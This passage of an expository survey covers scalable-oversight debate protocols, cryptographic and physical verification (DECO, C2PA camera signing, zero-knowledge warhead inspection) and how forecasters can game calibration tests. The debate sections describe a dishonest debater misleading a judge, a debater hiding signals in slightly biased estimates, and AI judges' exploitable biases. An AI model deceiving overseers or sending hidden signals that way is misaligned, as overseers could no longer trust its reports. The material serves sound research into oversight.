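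The impossibility proofs for one prover rely on a cheating prover who behaves as an honest one would in a different forest. Alice can still do that, but Bob answers according to the actual forest, and his answers lead the judge to the tree that matters. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's result about many provers doesn't apply here, because the provers in that result all work together against the verifier. It would apply if Alice and Bob secretly agreed to share the profit from selling a diseased forest.

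The original theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, asked for protocols in which the honest debater needs little more time than the computation itself, even against an unlimited liar. They require two things, for some c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
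- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever Alice does.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole run, Bob names one line he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that line. For the forest service's program in the previous section, Alice's record includes the condition of 10,000 trees. If Bob disputes the entry for one tree, the judge visits that tree. If he disputes the choice of plots, the judge recomputes one small step of the selection from the lines it depends on.

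This protocol needs at most one oracle call, and the program doesn't have to be robust. With a single prover, spot checks missed the fault four times out of five when one of a contract's 500 passages was faulty. In a debate, the honest opponent names the faulty passage, and the expert reads only that one.

### When the oracle's answers vary

People often answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that answers yes with some fixed probability for each question, independently each time. A liar could exploit this randomness. As Irving and colleagues had pointed out, she could choose each answer so that every step looks plausible but the final result is one that would almost never occur. The protocol for a noisy oracle prevents this by having the debaters produce the randomness together. For each question that the program asks:

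1. Alice states the probability p that the oracle would answer yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most p, the run continues with the answer yes, and otherwise with no.
3. Bob may stop the debate and dispute p. The judge then asks the oracle this one question r times. She rejects Alice's claim if the share of yes answers differs from p by 1/(4d) or more.

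If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the output of the run. For example, if Alice states a 70% probability of yes and the debaters pick 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 1.3. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.3, which is below 0.7, so the answer is yes. As long as one debater picks a number at random, neither can steer the result.

Alice can still misstate each estimate by less than the tolerance, and over thousands of steps these errors could add up. The theorem therefore requires the program to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that changing each answer's probability by at most some amount changes the probability of the final verdict by at most K times that amount. A program that asks one question and returns the answer has K = 1. If a program asks 101 readers and takes the majority, K is about 2 when each reader approves with probability 90%. K rises to about 7 when each approves with probability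 55%, because a small shift in opinion can then reverse the majority.

Under this condition, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. The number of oracle calls is "constant" in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the computation. With the values in the published protocol, d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192·d²·ln 100. For K = 1, this gives

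r = 192 · 150² · 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number of calls is about 80 million for K = 2 and nearly a billion for K = 7. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their theorem in the proof language Lean, with somewhat different constants, and advise readers to trust those when in doubt. The number is partly due to a cautious statistical bound, and by the usual normal approximation about two million calls would be enough for K = 1. But the required precision itself takes many calls, because the judge has to measure a probability to within 1/1200. A program that puts 10,000 questions to people would need far fewer calls if it were run directly.

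An honest debater following the same proof takes even more samples, about 60 million for each step of a 10,000-step program. The number of samples matters less when the oracle is human judgment, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect AI debaters to predict people's answers, and they count only the questions that real people answer. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and if Bob disputes the exclusion of a study, human raters judge whether that study is flawed. Their oracle may also include data from the physical world, but a debater can't predict the condition of a particular tree from general knowledge, so somebody has to look at it. Repeated looks at the same tree may not give independent answers.

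### When only one debater has seen the forest

These theorems assume that both debaters and the judge can consult the same oracle. Suppose only Alice has surveyed the forest, and she hides one infected tree. Bob may suspect that her count is too low, but he doesn't know which half to dispute. He can only guess at each of the twenty steps, so his chance of reaching the infected tree is 1 in 1,048,576.

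If only Bob has surveyed the trees, he can expose a false count, but he can also defeat a true one. Even if Alice has learned the right total from somebody else, she doesn't know how many infected trees are in each half, and her first wrong guess gives Bob a real error to point to. The guarantee therefore holds only if the honest debater has access to the trees. Since the judge doesn't know in advance who is honest, both debaters must have it.

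Suppose both debaters know the truth but the judge can't check the disputed step. Alice says that tree 300,000 was infected in June, Bob says it was healthy, and a fire has since destroyed it. Let Alice argue as an honest debater would if the tree had been infected, and Bob as an honest debater would if it had been healthy. The judge hears the same debate whether or not the tree was infected, so she accepts Alice's claim with the same probability. Completeness requires this probability to be above 1/2 if the tree was infected, and soundness requires it to be below 1/2 if the tree was healthy. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss whose result nobody reveals to the judge.

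The debaters can still argue about surviving evidence, such as a photograph taken in June. But the parties then need a rule for what the photograph would show about the tree, and the debate establishes only what follows from that rule.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a similar pair of cases to work out how little a judge needs to read. Suppose Alice claims that the number of infected trees is odd. About a million two-input gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's 20-bit number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total. At most two of these bits require her to visit a tree.

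Twenty bits would not be enough for the judge. Changing any one tree makes an odd number even, so for every tree there must be some debate that leads her to check it. A judge who reads twenty bits, one after another, can reach only 2^20 − 1 different places, one fewer than the number of trees. Even if she tosses coins and accepts a chance of error of up to 1/3, she needs at least 17 bits.

In general, the problems that a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a short piece of advice that depends only on the length of the input. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and both know the input. It also counts a bit of a message and a bit of the forest equally, although the judge can read a message at her desk.

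### Errors that nobody can find

An honest debater with full access may still be unable to find the error. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She and her opponent, Bob, can both use a fast test to learn that this is false. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Beth Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after such arguments had turned up in practical experiments.

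The protocol in which Alice writes out the whole run avoids the problem because Bob can check every line, but the full argument may be far too long to write down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol meant to keep the short, recursive form without requiring Bob to find the error. Alice divides a claim into parts, and Bob states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that part, and in the last round the judge consults the oracle. Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she was wrong.

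Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points otherwise, so her average gain is zero. She gains on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

An evasive Bob could use the same trick against a true argument. If a conclusion needs a hundred steps, all correct, he can claim that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. He then gives the conclusion no chance of being true, although his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if the argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most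 ρε of being wrong. ρ is 100 for the chain of a hundred steps and about 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the parts are true.

If Alice can find a stable argument whose parts she can answer, she earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points by being honest, where d is the number of rounds. If she lies, Bob can keep her average low with a strategy that uses her own as a subroutine. The size of Bob's strategy grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten parts. The guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, so Alice may get away with a lie about a particular one. The researchers first circulated the protocol in 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their definition of stability.

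*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that works for every question. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 plots are badly infected, meaning that most of the 99 trees in each of those plots are infected. She names 66 plots as badly infected. If her main claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so Bob has a 26% chance of picking a wrong one at random. Alice then names 66 trees in that plot as infected, Bob picks one at random, and the judge visits it. If Alice's main claim is false, a single debate exposes a lie with probability at least 6.6%, and 44 debates do so with probability 95%. The judge visits at most 44 of the 9,801 trees.

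If Alice had named only 50 of the 99 plots, one false claim would reverse the conclusion. Bob could then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she would lose even if all 50 claims were true, so the protocol can't confirm the result of a close vote.

Bob only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her claims and doesn't have to know anything about the trees. The protocol therefore also works if only Alice has surveyed the forest, although the judge could then toss the coins herself and do without Bob. It resembles the spot checks on robust programs in the previous section, and Li and colleagues note that a program that tolerates 2% wrong answers has a sensitivity of at most 50.

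They also proved that when each of d levels has sensitivity at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d oracle calls, even if Bob is honest and as helpful as possible. The bound counts Bob's own visits to the trees. If he has already examined all 9,801, the judge needs only one visit, because he can take her to a false entry. Bob can therefore do most of the checking, but for sensitive arguments, someone other than Alice has to do it.

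### What an honest debater can still choose

Debaters have some freedom in how they argue for a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who has a second aim besides winning. Suppose Alice rightly argues that the forest should close. If every owner's land has enough evidence to show this, she can present only the infected trees on a competitor's land, and all her statements will be true.

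Holland and colleagues analyse a version of this in the protocol for noisy oracles. Because the judge tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, Alice can send signals by stating them slightly too high or too low. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while her chance of winning hardly changes. As a partial remedy, they suggest that the opponent also look for errors in the same direction over many rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only this kind of signal.

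### Debates about a hidden text

To test debate without AI systems that know more than people, researchers often give the debaters information that the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and argued for different digits, one of them correct. They took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge, and could not lie about a pixel's value. When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. In those debates, the liar had to name a digit in advance. When it didn't have to, and won if the judge named any wrong digit, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

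In another, informal version, people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could describe anything but reveal only one pixel to the judge. One pixel was usually enough, because a debater who didn't use it to challenge a false description in effect admitted that the description was true.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with text. Two language models read a story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the debate but not the story, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the text word for word. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also used debates about a text that only the debaters could read. Each debater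 defended both answers in turn, since one answer may be easier to defend than the other.

The results are weaker when there is no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise earlier studies in which debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone, or helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. For their own experiments, they wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about real but little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in turns of at most 100 words. The human experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

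| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but they were still wrong 42% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant, while the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance. AI judges also have known weaknesses that debaters could exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions a preference for longer answers and for answers in particular positions.

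A hidden text comes close to meeting the assumptions of the debate theorems. Both debaters have the same complete text, and the judge can have any quoted passage checked against it with almost no effort and without error. The text doesn't change during the debate, and the question writers made sure that it contains the answers. If Alice quotes a sentence out of context, Bob can quote the context.

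Two debaters arguing about a forest may have walked through different parts of it in different months, and they may disagree about what counts as an infection. If Alice reports rot on tree 300,000, no program can check her report against the tree itself. Bob may never have seen the tree, and sending someone to look may cost more than the judge can afford. If both debaters were given a written survey of the forest, a program could once again check their claims, but only against the survey.

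## Signed measurements and jointly inspected objects

A written survey can settle a dispute about a forest only if the judge has reason to trust its author. Suppose the survey comes from sensors, one on each tree, that test the sap once a day and sign the result. A digital signature is a number that the sensor computes from the message and a secret key. Anybody with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly sign a different message. The prover collects the 1,048,576 signed readings and claims that 209,715 of them report an infection. The verifier can check the signatures and add up the readings herself, or the prover can send her a short argument that he holds a full set of validly signed readings with that total.

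A prover who only commits to a table can fill it with anything he likes. Here the sensors sign the entries, so he would need a sensor's key to change even one. The proof establishes that devices holding certain keys signed these values. Whether the values match the trees' actual condition depends on how the devices work and where they are.

### Proving what a website sent

Few trees have such a sensor, but many facts, such as a bank balance or a date of birth, are already recorded on a website. A person who can log in cannot easily prove to anyone else what the record contains, since a screenshot is easy to forge. TLS, the encryption protocol that websites use, doesn't help. The server signs its part of the opening exchange, but each later message carries only a tag computed from the message and a secret key that the server shares with the user. The tag convinces the user because he knows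 that he didn't write the message himself, but it should not convince anyone else, because he could have computed it.

Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this problem by keeping part of the key from the user until he can no longer cheat with it. Suppose an inspection agency keeps forest surveys on its website. A forest owner with a password wants to prove to a buyer that the latest survey of his forest found fewer than 10,000 infected trees, without showing her the rest of it. The owner is the prover and the buyer is the verifier:

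1. *Handshake.* Together they play the part of a single user. The server gets the tag key k = k_P + k_V, the prover gets only k_P, and the verifier gets only k_V. The prover alone gets the encryption key, so she cannot read the messages. The server needs no new software.
2. *Query.* The verifier has fixed the form of the question, and the prover fills in his password. They jointly compute the tag for it without revealing their shares of the key. He sends the query and receives an encrypted reply.
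3. *Commitment.* He sends her the encrypted messages, which binds him to their contents.
4. *Release of the key.* Only now does she send him k_V. He can check the tag on the reply, but it is too late to forge another one.
5. *Proof.* He proves that the encrypted messages contain a query of the agreed form and a correctly tagged reply, and that the number in the reply is below 10,000. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning that it reveals nothing else.

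Over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds. The proofs for three trial applications took between 3 and 13 seconds.

A prover can still try to mislead the verifier by quoting the server out of context. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a man with less than $1,000 in the bank sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000. When he opens his list of pending messages, the bank's server sends that text back to him. The proof therefore also has to show where the quoted text appears in the server's reply.

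The verifier learns that the server for this website answered this query with a reply that meets the condition. Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is honest and treat its reply as the truth. If the forest owner himself typed the survey into the agency's database, the proof is no better evidence for the survey than his own word.

The proof also convinces only a verifier who took part. Once she has released k_V, she and the prover could forge a whole session together, so anyone else has to trust that she did not. For automatic contracts on a blockchain, Zhang and colleagues suggest using several independent verifiers and requiring a majority to agree. This protects against a corrupt verifier, but not against a wrong database entry, which all the verifiers would confirm.

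### A camera that signed what it had not seen

Some cameras sign their pictures under C2PA, a standard maintained by a coalition of the same name. Nikon (2025) added this function to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) described a flaw that a reader, Adam Horshack, had found. The camera can blend several exposures into one picture, and the user can choose an existing file on the memory card as the first exposure, even if it came from a camera without the signing function. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the Z6III still signed the blended picture, which then passed authentication checks.

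Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, which was still officially in beta. It later stopped issuing certificates, the files that link a camera's key to Nikon. It also decided to revoke all those it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But a revocation works only if the verification software checks for it, and heise online's *Photo news* noted that other verification sites continued to accept the falsified images.

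Horshack forged the pictures without breaking the signature scheme or extracting a key. A camera with a valid key produced them, as their signatures indicated, but the scene had never been in front of its lens. Nikon can correct the blending function, but even a camera without any such fault will sign a photograph of a screen. In the forest, a prover can move a sensor from a dying tree to a healthy one and get authentic readings under the wrong tree's number.

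A verifier who suspects this can check the signed readings at 55 random trees, just as she would check a list the prover wrote himself. The signatures save her work afterwards. If each sensor erases its key when somebody detaches it, one round of 55 visits can support a year of daily surveys, which would otherwise take 20,075 visits. But she has to trust the erasing mechanism on a million trees she has never seen, and assume that a sensor that worked in January still works in June.

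### A warhead that the inspector may not see

In nuclear disarmament, both parties can stand beside the object in question, but one of them must not learn what is inside. Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to tell real ones from fakes. Otherwise, a country could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. But a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead may also reveal how to build one.

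Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol for this problem. Their first version, the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. The host (the prover) has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this without revealing the number. He prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles into both buckets. The inspector (the verifier) opens nine pairs of her choice and finds that the two buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and she counts both totals. If the bags are unequal, he can succeed only by preparing one pair with the opposite difference and hoping that she leaves that pair closed.

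This reveals a little about the number, because if a bucket ends up with three marbles, its bag held at most three. Fisch, Freund and Naor removed this leak in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (2014). Suppose each bag holds fewer than ten marbles. For each random number r from 0 to 9, the host prepares one pair of buckets with r marbles in each and another pair with r + 10 in each. He uses the pair that will bring each bucket's total to between 10 and 19, and destroys the other. If each bag holds seven marbles and r = 5, he uses the first pair and gets 12. If r = 1, the first pair would give only 8, so he uses the second and gets 18. Every total from 10 to 19 is equally likely, whatever the bags contain. If the inspector also decides at random which bag goes into which bucket, a cheat who prepares ten such sets of two pairs succeeds at most one time in twenty.

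### Detectors that the host has filled in advance

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced the marbles with neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and into an array of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The bubbles form a radiograph, an X-ray-like picture of the object that the inspector must never see.

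The host therefore exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, in private, so that they already contain the complement of the picture. Suppose the parties agree that each detector should finish with N_max = 1,200 bubbles, the number it would record with no object in the beam:

| Detector | Host's preload | Added by a genuine item | Final count | Added by a fake | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
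| 1 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,450 |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |

With a genuine item, the inspector sees about 1,200 bubbles in every detector, with random variation of about √1,200, or 35. Neither the count nor the variation reveals anything about the item, because both are the same however the 1,200 bubbles are divided between preload and measurement. She could have produced the same data with no item in the beam. The fake lets too many neutrons through to the second detector, producing 250 extra bubbles, about seven times the usual random variation.

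A dishonest host would prepare a preload that fits the fake. To prevent this, the inspection includes a *template*, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. The host presents the template, the item under test and two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on which object. If the fake differs clearly from the template, the host avoids detection only if the inspector matches each set with the object the host made it for. The chance of this is 1 in 2 for one round and 1 in 32 for five rounds.

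Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for n objects that the inspector tests together. If s of them are fakes and the host prepares s matching preloads, her random assignment fits everywhere with probability 1 divided by the number of ways to choose s objects out of n. His best choices are one fake or n − 1 fakes, both of which give 1/n. If a mismatched fake still passes with probability at most β, his total chance is at most

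1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

For ten objects and β = 0.1 this is 19%. A second round with new preloads reduces it to under 4%.

### Experiments with cubes, lead and uranium

The 2014 proposal rested on computer simulations. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), presented at Los Alamos, describes one that tested whether the detectors would reveal the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, or 7% of the tungsten in the object.

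Philippe and colleagues then built a small version, with aluminium and steel cubes under a hood in place of the warhead and seven detectors to record the neutrons. They measured how far the seven counts were from N_max, on a scale where an identical object scores about 7 on average.

| Object under the hood | Deviation | Probability of at least this deviation for an identical object |
|---|---|---|
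| Same as the template | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 × 10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake is a borderline case, because it would have passed if the parties had agreed to accuse an honest host no more than once in a hundred tests. More bubbles or repeated tests would separate the fake from the template more clearly. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy.

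Fast-neutron measurements also distinguish poorly between some materials, especially different isotopes of the same element. A host could exploit this by replacing weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper kind in the same shape. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, instead used gamma rays, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. After passing through the object, the rays hit a foil that the host has made from the same isotopes, and the detectors measure only what the foil gives off. A weak signal can result from more uranium in the object or less in the foil. Since the host keeps the foil's thickness secret, the inspector can't tell which, but she can compare the signal with the one from the template.

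In a test that used depleted uranium in place of a warhead, a genuine object differed from the template by 1.7 standard deviations. The difference was between 7.9 and 10.7 in three measurements where lead replaced all the uranium, and 4.6 where lead replaced half of it. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have classified all five measurements correctly. The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised signal and might be able to infer something from it.

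In the newest experiment, the inspector sees only two numbers. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter built from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, with no software or digital chips in which either side could hide something. It counts the neutrons that arrive in a time window when uranium-235 absorbs many of them, and then in a window when it does not. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The researchers also used a secret foil to disguise the object's composition. The test objects were flat plates, and the counter has not yet been tested on a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues add that no country has yet verified the dismantling of another's warheads under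 an arms control agreement.

### What the inspector still has to trust

Fisch and colleagues developed a general theory of such protocols. The prover wants to show that a physical object has a certain property, and his advantage over the verifier is access to the object, so he needs no greater computing power or secret knowledge. They replace each physical step, such as sealing a bucket or counting neutrons, with an ideal operation that always works as described, and prove mathematically that the resulting protocol is secure. The real protocol is then as secure as its physical steps, but mathematics can't show that a seal is impossible to open unnoticed, or that the list of operations includes everything a cheat might do.

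The same theory covers a suspect who wants to prove that his DNA differs from a crime-scene sample without revealing his DNA profile. The police hand his forensic team one of the two samples at random, and the team has to identify which it is. If the profiles are the same, the team can only guess, as in the protocol for showing that a distribution is not uniform. The team seals the test tubes so that the police can't substitute a third person's DNA to learn about that person. In a later paper, *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits*, Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that this framework lacked a general way to prove every physical property.

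For warheads, the most important assumption is that the template is genuine. A Sandia National Laboratories panel that reviewed the 2014 proposal pointed out that the protocol shows only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted template, all of them could be equivalent to an empty container (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The inspector might take the template from a missile on active duty, but the host could have planted a fake there.

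The panel suggested picking several deployed warheads at random and comparing them with each other. Suppose half the warheads in a large missile field are fakes of one design. If the inspector picks ten, the probability that all ten are fakes is about one in a thousand, and a mix of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison. To be confident of passing, the host would have to put fakes on nearly all his missiles and give up most of the weapons he was trying to keep. Once the inspector has accepted a template, somebody has to guard it between inspections so that the host can't swap it.

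She also has to know that the equipment works. If the beam were off and every detector had been preloaded to 1,200, any object would pass. The protocol therefore lets her monitor the neutron source and test the detectors afterwards. Marleau and colleagues suggest she might also bring an object that should fail. But a failed test reveals part of the preload, and therefore part of the secret picture. An honest host could cause the same leak by accidentally placing a warhead slightly out of line. The risk of exposing secrets may deter a host from cheating, but it also gives an honest host a reason to refuse the test.

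The host also has to trust the equipment, since it might secretly record his data. Kowitt and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, the host takes all but two apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. If she has altered two copies out of ten, the probability that both remain is one in 45. If she has altered only one, it remains one time in five, and the host would then depend on noticing a difference between the two instruments.

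### Compared with visiting random trees

A verifier who visits random trees doesn't depend on anyone else's instruments, but she will probably miss a rare infection. Signed readings from every tree can reveal a single infected one among a million if its sensor is in place and working. If the prover has tampered with that sensor, the verifier again has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding the tree on each visit. Signatures therefore help most when tampering with a few sensors is about as hard as tampering with many, for example because the maker has built the same protection into all of them. A flaw in that protection, like the one in Nikon's cameras, may then affect every sensor.

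With the warhead protocol, the inspector doesn't need to know what a genuine object looks like inside, but the protocol covers only the objects that the host brings. Glaser and Goldston treat hidden warheads as a separate problem. In the forest, a prover could use the same method to show that a hundred trees match a healthy one, but the verifier would learn nothing about the other trees unless she chose the hundred herself.

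A signed record can still serve as evidence after the object is gone, when a visit or joint inspection is no longer possible. In the debate about tree 300,000, the tree burned down before the judge could send anyone to look, but a signed reading from June would have survived. A verifier can check such a signature years later, although she can no longer check the sensor against the tree.

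## Forecasts and events that happen only once

A signed reading from June can show that tree 300,000 was infected, but no sensor records how likely the infection was. Suppose a prover says he has worked out how the disease spreads. Every Monday he announces the probability that a new infection will appear in the forest that week. The verifier patrols the forest and always learns whether one appeared. She wants to know whether his probabilities are right.

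When the claim was about insects, the verifier could trap as many as she needed, and each was an independent draw from the same distribution. With a forecast, the probability may change every week, depending on the weather and everything that has happened so far, and she can't run the season again. If the prover gives infection a 70% chance and none appears, he may still have been right, since his forecast left a 30% chance of that outcome.

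### Calibration

The usual test groups the weeks by forecast. The prover is *calibrated* if infections appeared in about 70% of the weeks for which he said 70%, in about 20% of those for which he said 20%, and so on. If he made the forecast p in n_p of t weeks, and infections appeared in a share r_p of those weeks, his calibration score is

C = Σ (n_p/t)·(r_p − p)², summed over the forecasts p that he used.

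A score of zero is perfect. Small examples in a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), *Calibration*, show how little this test demands. Suppose infections appear in every second week:

| Forecasts | Share of weeks with infections, for each forecast | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% and 100% in turn | 0% and 100% | 0 |
| 10% and 90% in turn | 0% and 100% | 0.01 |

The first prover knows only the average and the third knows almost everything, but the third has the worst score.

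The verifier can demand more by checking calibration separately on weeks she selects by a rule. Suppose new infections follow a repeating pattern of two weeks without any and then two weeks with some. A forecaster who says 50% every week is calibrated overall, and also on the even-numbered and the odd-numbered weeks. She can catch him by checking only the weeks that follow two weeks without new infections, because all of those weeks have new infections.

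### Passing without knowing anything

An ignorant prover can easily pass a weaker test that only compares his average forecast with the overall share of weeks with infections. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives the rule. He keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of weeks with infections. He says 50% in the first week, then 100% whenever the total is negative and 0% whenever it is positive. The total after every week is therefore ½ or −½. If it is −½, for example, he says 100%, so it stays at −½ if an infection appears and rises to ½ if none does. After 100 weeks his average forecast differs from the share of weeks with infections by half a percentage point, whatever happened in the forest.

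This rule fails a calibration test, which looks separately at the weeks for which he said 100%. No rule without randomness can always pass. If infections appear in exactly the weeks for which he says less than 50%, each of his forecasts is off by at least 50 points, and his score is at least 1/4. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a prover who knows nothing can become calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes if he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

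One way to do this is to randomize between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose he uses only multiples of 10%, and there have been three more infections than forecast in the weeks for which he said 40% and three fewer in the weeks for which he said 50%. For the next week he tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. An infection would increase the first error if he says 40% and reduce the second if he says 50%, and a week without one would do the opposite. On average the two effects nearly cancel, whether or not there is an infection. He can always find such a pair of neighbours unless one of his forecasts has no error, because there can't be too few infections when he says 0% or too many when he says 100%. With finer steps than 10%, he can bring his long-run score as close to zero as he likes. This works even against an opponent who controls the infections and knows his rule and his past forecasts,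 as long as the opponent can't foresee the next coin toss.

Checking only the weeks selected by a rule doesn't stop the forecaster either. The 2011 survey describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that he can eventually be calibrated simultaneously for every selection rule a computer could carry out.

### The general theorem

An ignorant prover can pass other tests besides calibration. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of weeks and accepts an honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process governs the infections. It shows that an ignorant prover also has a way to pass such a test with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

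Suppose a test lasts one week and may reject an honest prover at most 5% of the time. If the true probability is 50%, each outcome happens half the time, so the test has to accept the forecast "50%" whichever one occurs. Anyone can therefore pass by saying 50%.

For longer tests, the proof uses a game in which an opponent called Nature chooses the outcomes and the prover wins if he passes the test. Suppose Nature must announce its strategy, which may involve randomness, before the prover forecasts. Whatever strategy it announces, the prover can forecast with that strategy's probabilities. The strategy is itself a process that could govern the infections, so the test must accept him with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomize in such a game does as well moving first as moving second. So the prover has a single random mixture of forecasts that passes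 with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever outcomes Nature chooses.

In the argument with two forests, the cheat copied an honest prover from another forest, and the verifier couldn't look at the real forest. Here the verifier sees every outcome in the real forest, but that still doesn't help. She has promised to accept the truth whatever it is, and one history isn't enough to rule out the cheat's mixture.

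Olszewski and Sandroni proved a version for tests in which the verifier may collect data forever and reject at any time. The ignorant prover can then pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes. Their theorem requires the test to be *future-independent*, meaning that the decision to reject may depend only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to tests that give a verdict only after an infinite sequence of outcomes.

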